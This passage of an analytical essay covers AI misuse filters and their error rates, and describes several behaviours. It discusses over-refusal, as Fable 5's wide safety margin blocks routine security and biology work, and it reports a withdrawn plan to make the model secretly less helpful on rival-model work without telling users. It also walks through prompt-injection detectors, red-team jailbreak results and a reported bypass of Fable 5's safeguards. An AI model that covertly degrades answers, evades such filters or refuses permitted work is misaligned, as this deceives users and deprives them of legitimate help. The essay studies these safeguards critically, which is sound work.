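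These cases support the premise that some benign and malicious users look alike, even to an investigator with much more information than a filter. They don't show how common such users are, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and doesn't know which of the scientists, if any, meant harm.

Users may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so even a classifier that judged intent perfectly would find no harmful intent in them.

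According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic acted on the combination of sensitive research and attempts to conceal it. Some of that concealment is weak evidence of weapons research, because anyone who uses Claude from an unsupported region has to disguise their location, whatever their work. Hiding the subject of the research is more suspicious. In the toxin case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports, but confidentiality rules could explain that request.

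Anthropic could close the accounts without proving harmful intent because the users had already evaded its regional restrictions. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts of potential concern in 30 days of activity. Anthropic couldn't be certain what the researchers intended, so nobody can calculate the precision of the whole process, meaning the share of those efforts that were real threats.

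Closing accounts didn't end the activity either. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days. The platform's developer also routed biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models.

The people who worry Anthropic most are probably the most likely to hide their intent. Anthropic says that openly malicious intent is often a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated. Skilled users can present dangerous work as legitimate research. As an example of real research of this kind, Anthropic cites the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

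Intent classification works worst on people skilled enough to disguise a weapons project, and they may include some of the most dangerous users. A sceptic could argue that such people need little help from a chatbot, and Anthropic's evaluations supported that view for its 2025 models, which it says were well below the level needed to assist sophisticated users. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for current models.

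### Training on look-alikes

A developer can train a filter to rely less on misleading words by adding hard negatives, which are benign examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones. If "ignore" appears in both attacks and many harmless sentences, the word does little to distinguish them, so the filter learns to use features that do.

Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, trained a detector for email assistants on two collections of prompt-injection data. It flagged 65.2% of the harmless trigger-word sentences in NotInject. When they added some of those sentences to the training data, it flagged only 0.6% of the rest. Its F1 score on BIPIA, one of the attack collections, fell slightly, from 0.770 to 0.730.

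Raising the threshold worked much worse. At a threshold where about 5% of NotInject sentences triggered the detector, it caught 36.9% of the BIPIA attacks.

The 0.6% is probably lower than real users would experience, because the training and test sentences came from the same source and Shire and Kim's results suggest that such gains carry over poorly to real text. An operator would do better to collect hard negatives from the filter's false positives, as long as reviewers check that they are benign.

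Hashmi and colleagues also gave their detector information about purpose that an attacker's email can't easily change. They compared the user's request with the instructions in a retrieved email. If the user wants a summary and the email contains instructions to message a stranger, the mismatch is suspicious however politely the email is worded. At a strict threshold, versions with these checks had an F1 of about 0.73 on BIPIA, compared with 0.18 for a version without them.

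The comparison is possible because the user's own request shows what the user wants. The printer request has no such record, because the only person who says what the script is for is the person whose intent the filter has to classify.

Even with these checks, the detector caught only 2.3% of the attacks in another collection, from NVIDIA. The team then prompted GPT-4.1-mini, which had no special training for the task, to give a probability of attack and a short reason. It caught 75.2% of the same attacks, with about the same false-positive rate on NotInject as the detector.

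### Guards that reason about purpose

That result suggests a general language model can work out well what an instruction would make an assistant do. Identifying what a person wants is harder, because the model may see only the wording.

Yuan and colleagues sent two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics to OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason about safety rules before answering or refusing. Neither request mentioned harming people. When the request read like an engineering exercise, o3 treated it as a design problem and answered in full. It refused the blunter version, concluding that the user wanted dangerous instructions.

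If the information itself determines the risk, at least one of those decisions must be wrong. Both could be defensible if the blunter wording is more common among people who mean harm, but only until those people learned to write more like engineers. The example is about a model's own refusals, but a separate guard that reasons about purpose would have to interpret the same wording.

### Written rules with exceptions

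A developer can avoid some guesses about intent by writing rules about acts, as Sharma and colleagues did in the constitution for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. Its harmless categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while the harmful ones include buying restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production.

The team used a language model to write requests in each category, along with both harmless and harmful answers to them. They translated and reworded these examples to add variety, and included harmless requests collected from contractors. They found that describing permitted content was essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. The permitted categories provide examples of questions about chemicals that the classifier should allow.

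A rule about acts treats all users alike, whatever their aims, and is easier to apply consistently than a judgement about intent. A student who asks about the properties of bleach gets an answer without having to say why they asked. But the rule also blocks a chemist who is licensed to purify a restricted substance, whatever explanation they give.

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that their improved classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In automated tests on jailbreak attempts not used in training, the model refused more than 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them.

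The best-known result from that work comes from an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The team invited 405 people to attack it and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of them got answers to all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. That record against human attackers should not be combined with the 0.38 points, which belong to the later version.

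In a later statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic said it had reduced false positives tenfold since first describing them, and by half since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

### Judging the reply and escalating doubtful cases

The exchange classifier described by Cunningham and colleagues first scores the prompt alone, then rescores the exchange as each batch of words in the reply appears. The reply gives it better evidence about what the model is being used to do. A vague request about printers could produce an inventory tool or an intrusion tool, and the classifier can detect which one the model is writing. But the reply adds no information about whether the user works in the building.

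Running a large classifier on every reply takes a lot of compute, so the team tried a two-stage version. A smaller classifier, which needs about a third as much compute, scored everything and sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Together they used about 43% (1/3 + 0.10) of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the smaller classifier accounted for about 77% of that.

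The first threshold has to be low, because anything the small classifier misses never reaches the larger one. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the whole system catches about 93%. The team set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its internal attack examples.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. During training, the team averaged the probe's scores over several neighbouring tokens so that a single alarming word would be less likely to flag an entire reply. Hard negatives serve the same purpose.

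In the table, a serious vulnerability is a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Costs are relative to the older design.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 0.019 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.009 | 1.5 |
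| Two-stage exchange classifier | 0.009 | about 0.3 |
| Two stages with a probe | 0.005 | about 0.04 |

The fall in compute is much better established than the fall in vulnerabilities. The exchange classifier's rate is based on only two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. If it were no more robust than the older design, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The team also changed the protected model between the first two tests, and the questions and rewards before the third. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

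Cunningham and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the final version had a flag rate of 0.05% in a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without blocking anything. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody got this version to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

These gains come from better analysis of the exchange. A larger classifier still processes the same text, so it can't distinguish between two users who send the same request and receive the same reply. Escalating to human investigators can help distinguish them, because investigators may gather new evidence, as Anthropic's did in the chikungunya case.

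### Whether attackers could copy innocent wording

In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) trained a filter to recognise when people ask about crimes for legitimate reasons. The test data combine benign Chinese questions about law and compliance with a larger number of prompts that break the rules, some of them disguised. One benign question is whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article of the law.

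Before training, the model behind the filter flagged 85 of the 238 benign prompts, or 35.7%. After training, it flagged one, or 0.4%. Its miss rate on 369 violations also fell, from 15.4% to 1.6%, so a looser threshold alone can't explain the drop in false positives. With 238 benign prompts, the actual false-positive rate on similar questions could be as high as 2.3%.

Understanding context may explain less of this improvement than readers would infer from the headline figures. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies flagged 5.9% of the same benign prompts and missed 3.8% of the violations, so word choice alone separates most of the benign prompts from the violations in this test.

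Chen also kept the sensitive keywords the same and varied the words that signal an inquiry, such as a phrase asking whether something is a crime. The untrained model's estimated probability of a violation stayed above 0.88. The trained filter gave benign inquiries a probability of about 0.003 and attacks about 0.992. Honest users need the filter to make this distinction, but it also means that the person sending the prompt can greatly change the filter's estimate with a few words of framing.

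Phrasing a request as a legal question doesn't always help an attacker. If someone asks whether an act is illegal, the model should explain the law, which is harmless whatever the person wanted. The danger is a prompt that looks like an inquiry but leads the model to give practical help. COGNIT-Guard can't detect this because it scores the prompt before the model answers, but an exchange classifier placed after it could.

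Chen reports no test in which attackers studied the filter and adapted their wording to it. COGNIT-Guard's remaining errors include disinformation presented as academic work, which suggests that innocent framing sometimes succeeds. Hashmi and colleagues ran such a test on their own detector. Adding random benign emails to attacks didn't reduce recall, but adding words chosen with knowledge of the detector's internal weights did. Their detector adds up a weight for each word, which makes it easy to find words that help an attack get through, so COGNIT-Guard may be harder to fool. Chen has published the code, so other researchers could test this.

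Chen's test also excludes the hardest cases. Two people labelled each prompt by reading it, and a third settled their disagreements. Readers can't see a user's intent, so the labels record what a prompt appears to be for. Chen then removed duplicate prompts, so the test can't contain the same words from an honest user and a malicious one. The 0.4% shows that the filter can learn to judge these prompts much as careful readers would, but not that it can detect intent.

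The filter was also much less accurate outside its specialty. On 2,100 general safety questions in Chinese, training only on compliance prompts raised the false-positive rate from 24.7% to 27.0%. Adding 458 general examples to the training data lowered it to 19.8%, but the filter still flagged about one benign question in five.

### Limiting the detail in a reply

When intent is unclear, a model can also give an answer that would be safe for anyone to have. OpenAI calls this safe completions and introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates it with a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, where the user might be preparing a holiday show or building explosives.

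Yuan and colleagues trained the model to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In a second stage of training, graders scored each reply for helpfulness and for safety, both from 0 to 1, and multiplied the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Suppose a detailed answer to a dual-use question scores 1.0 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A general overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety gets a reward of 0.6, and a bare refusal that scores 0.1 and 1.0 gets 0.1. The model learns to give the overview. If the question is harmless, the detailed answer scores 1.0 on both and gets the highest reward.

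OpenAI also changed its rule for unsafe content. The rule used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, but now depends on whether the reply would provide "meaningful facilitation", which means making a harmful act materially easier. Under this rule, the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work but may not give instructions.

To test the method, the team compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They generated four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. Its safe replies were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

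Politer refusals can account for much of the gain in the last result, because the scale gives the lowest score to a flat refusal and higher scores to safety information or lawful alternatives. The team also scored helpfulness only for replies it had graded safe. The two versions may have been safe on different prompts, which would mean their average scores aren't directly comparable.

Safe completions avoid one consequence of the limiting argument, because the model no longer has to choose between full help and none for everyone who sends the same text. But honest users still lose some help. GPT-5 declined to give the figures in the pyrotechnics example and instead recommended safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment. A licensed technician who needed the figures would be no better off than after a refusal. The filter's false-positive rate wouldn't include this loss, since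 no filter acted.

The developer still has to decide how much detail the model may give. Professionals get only general information if the limit is too strict, but if it is too lax, an attacker can collect useful details from several replies that each seem harmless. An operator who buys access to the model can't adjust this limit the way they could adjust a filter's threshold, because it is part of how the model writes.

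Stated intent still matters under OpenAI's policy. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even a general question that it would otherwise answer. This penalises candour, but an attacker gains little by lying, because hiding their intent should get them only information that OpenAI considers safe to give.

The approach works best when a partial answer is useful. A biology student may be satisfied with an explanation of how a toxin affects cells. A partial answer is much less useful to someone who asks for the printer script, because they need a working script to find printers, and that script is the operational detail. Many cybersecurity requests are like this.

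The published comparison covers models from 2025, so it doesn't show how well the method works in OpenAI's later models. OpenAI doesn't rely on the method alone. In 2026 it ran separate cyber filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, and those filters still need thresholds.

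## Blocking some benign requests on purpose

When a filter can't tell what a request is for, its operator can decide in advance to block it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that it knows are likely benign, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls these likely benign requests a safety margin.

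Under the cost rule, any threshold below 50% creates a margin, because the filter blocks some requests that are probably benign. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a much larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model. Over the next three months, Anthropic announced three large cuts in how often its filters acted, each with a different mix of causes.

### Why an operator would want a margin

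A margin catches harmful requests with borderline scores. In the worked example, lowering the coding assistant's threshold from 2.27 to 1.27 raises recall from 77% to 96%, but it also raises the share of benign requests blocked from 1.2% to about 10%. If attackers disguise their requests well enough to bring the average harmful score down from 3 to 2, recall falls to 77% with the lower threshold, compared with 39% with the original one.

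Anthropic's other reason for blocking some benign requests is that this margin limits what a minor jailbreak can reach. If all cybersecurity requests were lined up from clearly safe to clearly dangerous, the filter's boundary would sit well before the first dangerous one. A minor jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary would reach only requests that the filter was blocking as a precaution.

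Blocking some benign requests as a safety margin works only against jailbreaks that succeed gradually. Someone with a universal jailbreak, or one that unlocks a single dangerous behaviour, can already get past a margin of any width.

In a later post, Anthropic listed what its cyber filters are meant to block, in four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, help attackers far more than defenders. The filters should block all of them.
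- High-risk dual uses include penetration testing and writing exploits. Security professionals do this work every day, but Fable 5 blocks it because the filter can't check who has authorisation.
- Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction, and this is where most of the margin lies.
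- Benign uses include debugging, patching, log analysis and incident response. The filters aren't meant to block these, and Anthropic puts any blocks that do occur down to the margin.

Anthropic chose a setting that it knew would block some benign requests in the margin, and it still calls these blocks false positives. To avoid them, it has to narrow the margin or build a classifier that scores these requests further from the harmful ones.

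### Fable 5's launch in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of security organisations, and released Fable 5 to the public with new filters. When the filters flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead and the user was told. Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

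Biology had the widest margin. Anthropic's earlier filters had covered a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and the company was no longer sure that was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with risky research, which its models had become much better at. In one test, the models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8.

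Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, and the rate for any one group could be very different. A virologist, for example, would see a fallback in nearly every session.

Anthropic expected complaints. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the launch was "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus 4.8.

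The safety margin soon affected security specialists. According to a report on longform.social, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Fable 5 rerouted routine incident-response and forensic work in his first tests. The report suggested that the filters might be detecting cybersecurity as a subject without distinguishing defenders from attackers. Lee's tests were early and informal, but Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use.

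Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. In August, after the first large improvement, Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The launch filters held up well against attack. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty work, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short period of testing. These tests covered the whole system, so they don't show how much the margin contributed, and a narrower one might have worked nearly as well.

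### A bypass that stayed inside the margin

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

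Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model it tested could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work, which would mean the margin had worked as intended.

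By Anthropic's account, the reported technique gave attackers nothing new, but the company still tightened the filter by training a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said the change would also flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, so users lost some harmless help.

The decision makes more sense once the consequences of a miss include how other people react to it. In June, outsiders couldn't easily tell a minor bypass from a serious one, so a bypass that may have done no harm led to more than two weeks without the product. Anthropic's second argument for a margin assumes that a minor bypass does little damage because the content behind it is low-risk, which leaves out those reactions.

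As a longer-term answer, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale covers how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. If governments accepted such a scale, developers would have less reason to tighten a filter after a harmless bypass.

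### What lay behind each reduction

The three later announcements gave similar percentages for different things. All the figures are Anthropic's own.

| Date (2026) | Filter | Reported change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Cyber filter on Claude Opus 5 | About 85% fewer interventions expected | Fable 5 |
| 7 August | Biology filter on Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks | Fable 5 before the update |
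| 1 September | Cyber filter on Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session | Earlier safeguards on Fable 5 |

**July.** Opus 5 is a cheaper model than Fable 5, so the first figure compares two products, and users who stayed on Fable 5 did not get the improvement. *Claude Opus 5* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports a similar result for one coding benchmark, where the share of tasks that triggered the filters fell from 42% to 5%. Mowshowitz asked why Anthropic couldn't apply the same improvement to Fable 5.

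Part of the difference comes from a change in the rules. Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's filter blocked, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own software's source code and attackers often don't. The rule still blocks some defenders, such as a hospital that wants to check software it bought without the source code.

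Anthropic also made Opus 5's cyber filters less strict because it considered the model less dangerous. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes them as proportionally less restrictive than Fable 5's. Under the cost rule, a looser filter makes sense if the harmful requests it misses do less harm. In one test, Opus 5 turned known browser flaws into full working exploits in 52% of attempts, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the UK's AI Security Institute judged an early version to be about as good as Mythos 5 at simulated attacks on company networks, which weakens the case for a much looser filter.

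The July change has the best published evidence on missed misuse. Anthropic charted the share of harmful examples that each model's filters caught and described Opus 5's coverage as nearly the same as Fable 5's. Blocking of vulnerability searches in compiled programs fell slightly. In real cybersecurity traffic from earlier models, blocks on defensive coding fell a lot. If the filters still caught about as much misuse while blocking less permitted work, the classifier probably got better at telling the two apart.

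But a language model applying Anthropic's policy decided which of those coding sessions were purely defensive. If that model and the filter make the same mistakes, the measurement won't reveal them.

The August biology update brought the new rules and retraining described earlier, and Anthropic's diagram of it also shows the filter's boundary moving closer to the harmful side. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. If traffic didn't change and the new filter catches everything it is still meant to block, the launch filter's precision under the August rules was at most about 15%, meaning that no more than about 15 of every 100 earlier fallbacks involved content those rules still block.

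The 85% drop could also mean that the new filter misses some content it should block. Suppose 20 of the 100 earlier fallbacks involved content that the new rules still block, and the new filter catches only 15 of them. Fallbacks fall by 85%, but a quarter of that content now gets through. Recall before and after the update would distinguish the two cases, but Anthropic's announcement gives neither figure.

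In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the result differently, reporting that the biology filters fire 85% less often on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure covered all biology-related fallbacks. The two descriptions agree only if very few of the original fallbacks came from dual-use requests, or if the filters now miss many dual-use requests. Loose wording is the most likely explanation, but it leaves the size of the improvement uncertain.

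In September, Fable 5.1 adopted Opus 5's rule on source code, and Anthropic attributes part of the 60% drop in interventions to that change. The smaller that part is, the more the filter itself improved. Suppose the old filter intervened ten times in a given amount of work and the new one intervenes four times. If four of the original ten were vulnerability searches that the rules now allow, the new filter avoided only two of the other six interventions. If only one was such a search, it avoided five of the other nine.

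The same announcement describes the change both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions. These are different quantities, because interventions include correct blocks. The announcement gives no recall figure.

It's also unclear how much the filter has improved since launch. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably include the stricter classifier of 30 June. If that classifier had raised interventions by half, a 60% cut would leave them only 40% below the launch level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 does confirm that false positives are lower than at launch.

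Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in Fable 5.1's filters because the new model is better at cyberattacks, and says these filters are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A harmful request that the filters miss can do more damage with a more capable model, so a developer can have good reason to block many benign requests even after improving its classifier.

### Fallback as a cheaper error

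Anthropic argues that users have a far better experience when Opus answers than when Fable refuses outright. The size of the benefit depends on how much better Fable is than Opus at the task. A user who wants help reading a blood test may not notice the switch to Opus, but one who came to Fable because Opus had already failed gets almost nothing from it.

The company can therefore reduce the harm from false positives without changing the filter. When Opus 5 came out in July, Anthropic began sending flagged biology requests to it instead of to Opus 4.8, so biologists whose requests were wrongly flagged got better answers. Flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8.

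Customers who build on Anthropic's API had to turn the fallback on, and otherwise received a block. An intervention can also ruin a long task. In Anthropic's results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

The cost rule extends to a choice between answering, falling back and refusing. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, b the burden of a fallback on a benign user as a share of the burden of a refusal, and h the share of the harm that a fallback prevents. Falling back beats answering when

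p / (1 − p) > (b / h) × (C_FP / C_FN),

and refusing beats falling back when

p / (1 − p) > ((1 − b) / (1 − h)) × (C_FP / C_FN).

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and a fallback is a tenth as burdensome as a refusal and prevents 90% of the harm. The operator should then answer normally when p is below about 0.011%, fall back when p is between 0.011% and 0.9%, and refuse when p is higher. Without a fallback, the operator should refuse whenever p is above 0.1%.

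This helps some benign users and hurts others. Benign requests that score between 0.1% and 0.9% get a weaker answer instead of a refusal, but those between 0.011% and 0.1% get a weaker answer instead of the full one they would have had before. A fallback justifies a wider margin because a weaker answer harms benign users less than a refusal does, so it makes sense that Anthropic's widest margin came with one.

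The calculation also depends heavily on h. Opus 4.8 could also find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so sending those requests to it prevented almost no harm. When the weaker model can do the same work, a fallback only inconveniences the user. Fallback makes the most sense in fields where the stronger model can do something dangerous that the weaker one can't, and Anthropic's evaluations suggest that advanced biology is one of them.

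### Whether the margin was worth it

The strongest argument for the margin is that it let everyone else use the model sooner. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the unfiltered model was never available to users, so the realistic alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting Opus all the time. Mowshowitz still wants Anthropic to cut the 5% to 1% and then to 0.1%.

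I find that argument persuasive for most users, even biologists, who lost nothing they had before the launch. It doesn't apply to the change of 30 June, which took away help that Fable 5 had already been giving. It also relies on Anthropic's judgement that a narrower margin would have been too dangerous, and nobody outside the company can check that judgement without recall figures for different settings.

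The margin is easier to defend in biology than in cybersecurity. A single miss in biology could contribute to a catastrophe, and the earlier calculation showed that blocking a large share of benign requests is justified when a miss is harmful enough relative to a false positive. In cybersecurity, blocking also reduces safety, because defenders send many of the requests in the margin. Blocking deprived Hugging Face's security team of help during the July break-in, although log analysis and incident response are both on Anthropic's benign list. Mowshowitz partly blames Hugging Face for not using Anthropic's verification programme, but a team may not have time to apply during an incident.

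Critics can also point out that blocking a request does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from another model. Much of the margin consists of vulnerability searches that other tools can already do, and Anthropic itself considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix flaws that many other models can find.

Anthropic would answer that it blocks the whole band to stop the few dangerous requests in it. Whether that justifies blocking the benign ones depends on how many dangerous requests there are. The company could find out by having reviewers label a random sample from the band, and publishing the result would do more to settle the argument than reporting another percentage cut in interventions.

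Users also have trouble contesting a margin if they can't see its edge. At launch, Anthropic planned to hide one set of safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's plan to make Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop rival frontier models, without telling the user or switching to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It abandoned the policy after an outcry from researchers, and its help pages now list such work among the requests it visibly blocks.

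A hidden safeguard of this kind is worse for honest users than a refusal. They don't know to appeal, rephrase or switch tools, and they may trust a poor answer. It also skews the operator's data, since people don't report false positives they never notice.

Even when users can see that a fallback has happened, they may not know what caused it. Anthropic explains that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Rewording the question won't help if the cause is a paragraph in an attached file.

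One security argument for saying less is that attackers learn from every block they can see. Anthropic's tests suggest that the risk is manageable. In one test, an automated attacker could call the protected model up to 400 times, see when the filter blocked it, and go back to try another approach. Its success rate was still very low against both Fable 5 and Opus 5.

Better monitoring could eventually let Anthropic answer more of the requests in the margin. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that has Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it replies. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't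 account for misuse that both systems miss.

A false positive in monitoring affects the user much less than a block does, because the user already has the answer. But monitoring reduces privacy, since people may review flagged conversations and Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention for these models partly to detect misuse. It also cannot take back a dangerous reply. This is a bigger problem for a biology question, where one answer may be enough to do harm, than for a cyberattack that takes hundreds of requests, where Anthropic can close the account partway through.

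## Looser filters for verified users

Claude Fable 5 blocks penetration testing even for professionals because its filter can't check who has authorisation. Anthropic and OpenAI now do some of that checking outside the filter. They ask users to prove who they are and what work they do, then move those who pass to an access tier with looser filtering.

Verification helps when the text of a request can't show whether the user is legitimate. In the example of the 99 administrators and one intruder, all 100 send the same request for a printer-password script. If 60 of the administrators verify their identity and job and the intruder can't, the filter can answer those 60 and block the other 39 administrators and the intruder.

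Verifying a user lowers the estimated probability that their request is harmful, even before the filter evaluates the request. Suppose missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, so the filter should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. A request for help with an exploit might have a 0.5% chance of being harmful when it comes from the general public. If misuse is a tenth as common among verified users, the same request from a verified user has a 0.05% chance, and the filter should allow it.

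People who don't verify can end up worse off. In the printer example, the intruder is now one of 40 unverified users instead of one of 100 users, so under the cost rule, the default filter must be stricter than before. The stricter filter also applies to honest administrators who never heard of the program.

### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began in April 2026 with one level of access. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Project Glasswing is an earlier scheme that gave Anthropic's strongest model to organisations securing critical software, and its members move to the highest tier. The table follows the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

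| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
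| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Each tier requires stronger evidence than the one before. For the Defense tier, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work and accept the terms.

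To qualify for the Red Team tier, an in-house team must document its employer's security program, for example with an independent audit report or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and offer proof of skill. An established testing firm can qualify with one item, such as a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Applicants for the Specialized tier must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids and explain what the Red Team tier stops them from doing. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

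Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The tiers loosen only the cyber filters, so an approved penetration tester who asks about biological viruses is subject to the same biology filter as everyone else.

Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems, plus independent bug bounty research. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a separate approval for each service it sells. Under the most widely available form of this approval, the firm's staff operate the model, and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

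Verification establishes who a user is and what job they do, but not whether they have permission to attack a particular machine. In-house red teams confirm to Anthropic that they get permission for each test, and Anthropic relies on them to do so. The model is unlikely to catch tests that lack permission. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify.

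### Programs for biologists and OpenAI's customers

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. It gives vetted researchers and organisations looser life-science filters on the Mythos models, which are the same models as Fable with fewer safeguards. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and said in September that it expected to open enrolment soon. By late November, life scientists could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

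Many scientists may gain little from applying. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. But the test covers more than biology, and a virologist would presumably see a much bigger difference.

OpenAI's equivalent program for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber. According to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders under this program on 30 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's program launched. HaystackID reports that a week later OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive variant of GPT-5.5, to vetted defenders including Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk. A user on bubbles.town who had enrolled in OpenAI's program described Anthropic's as similar.

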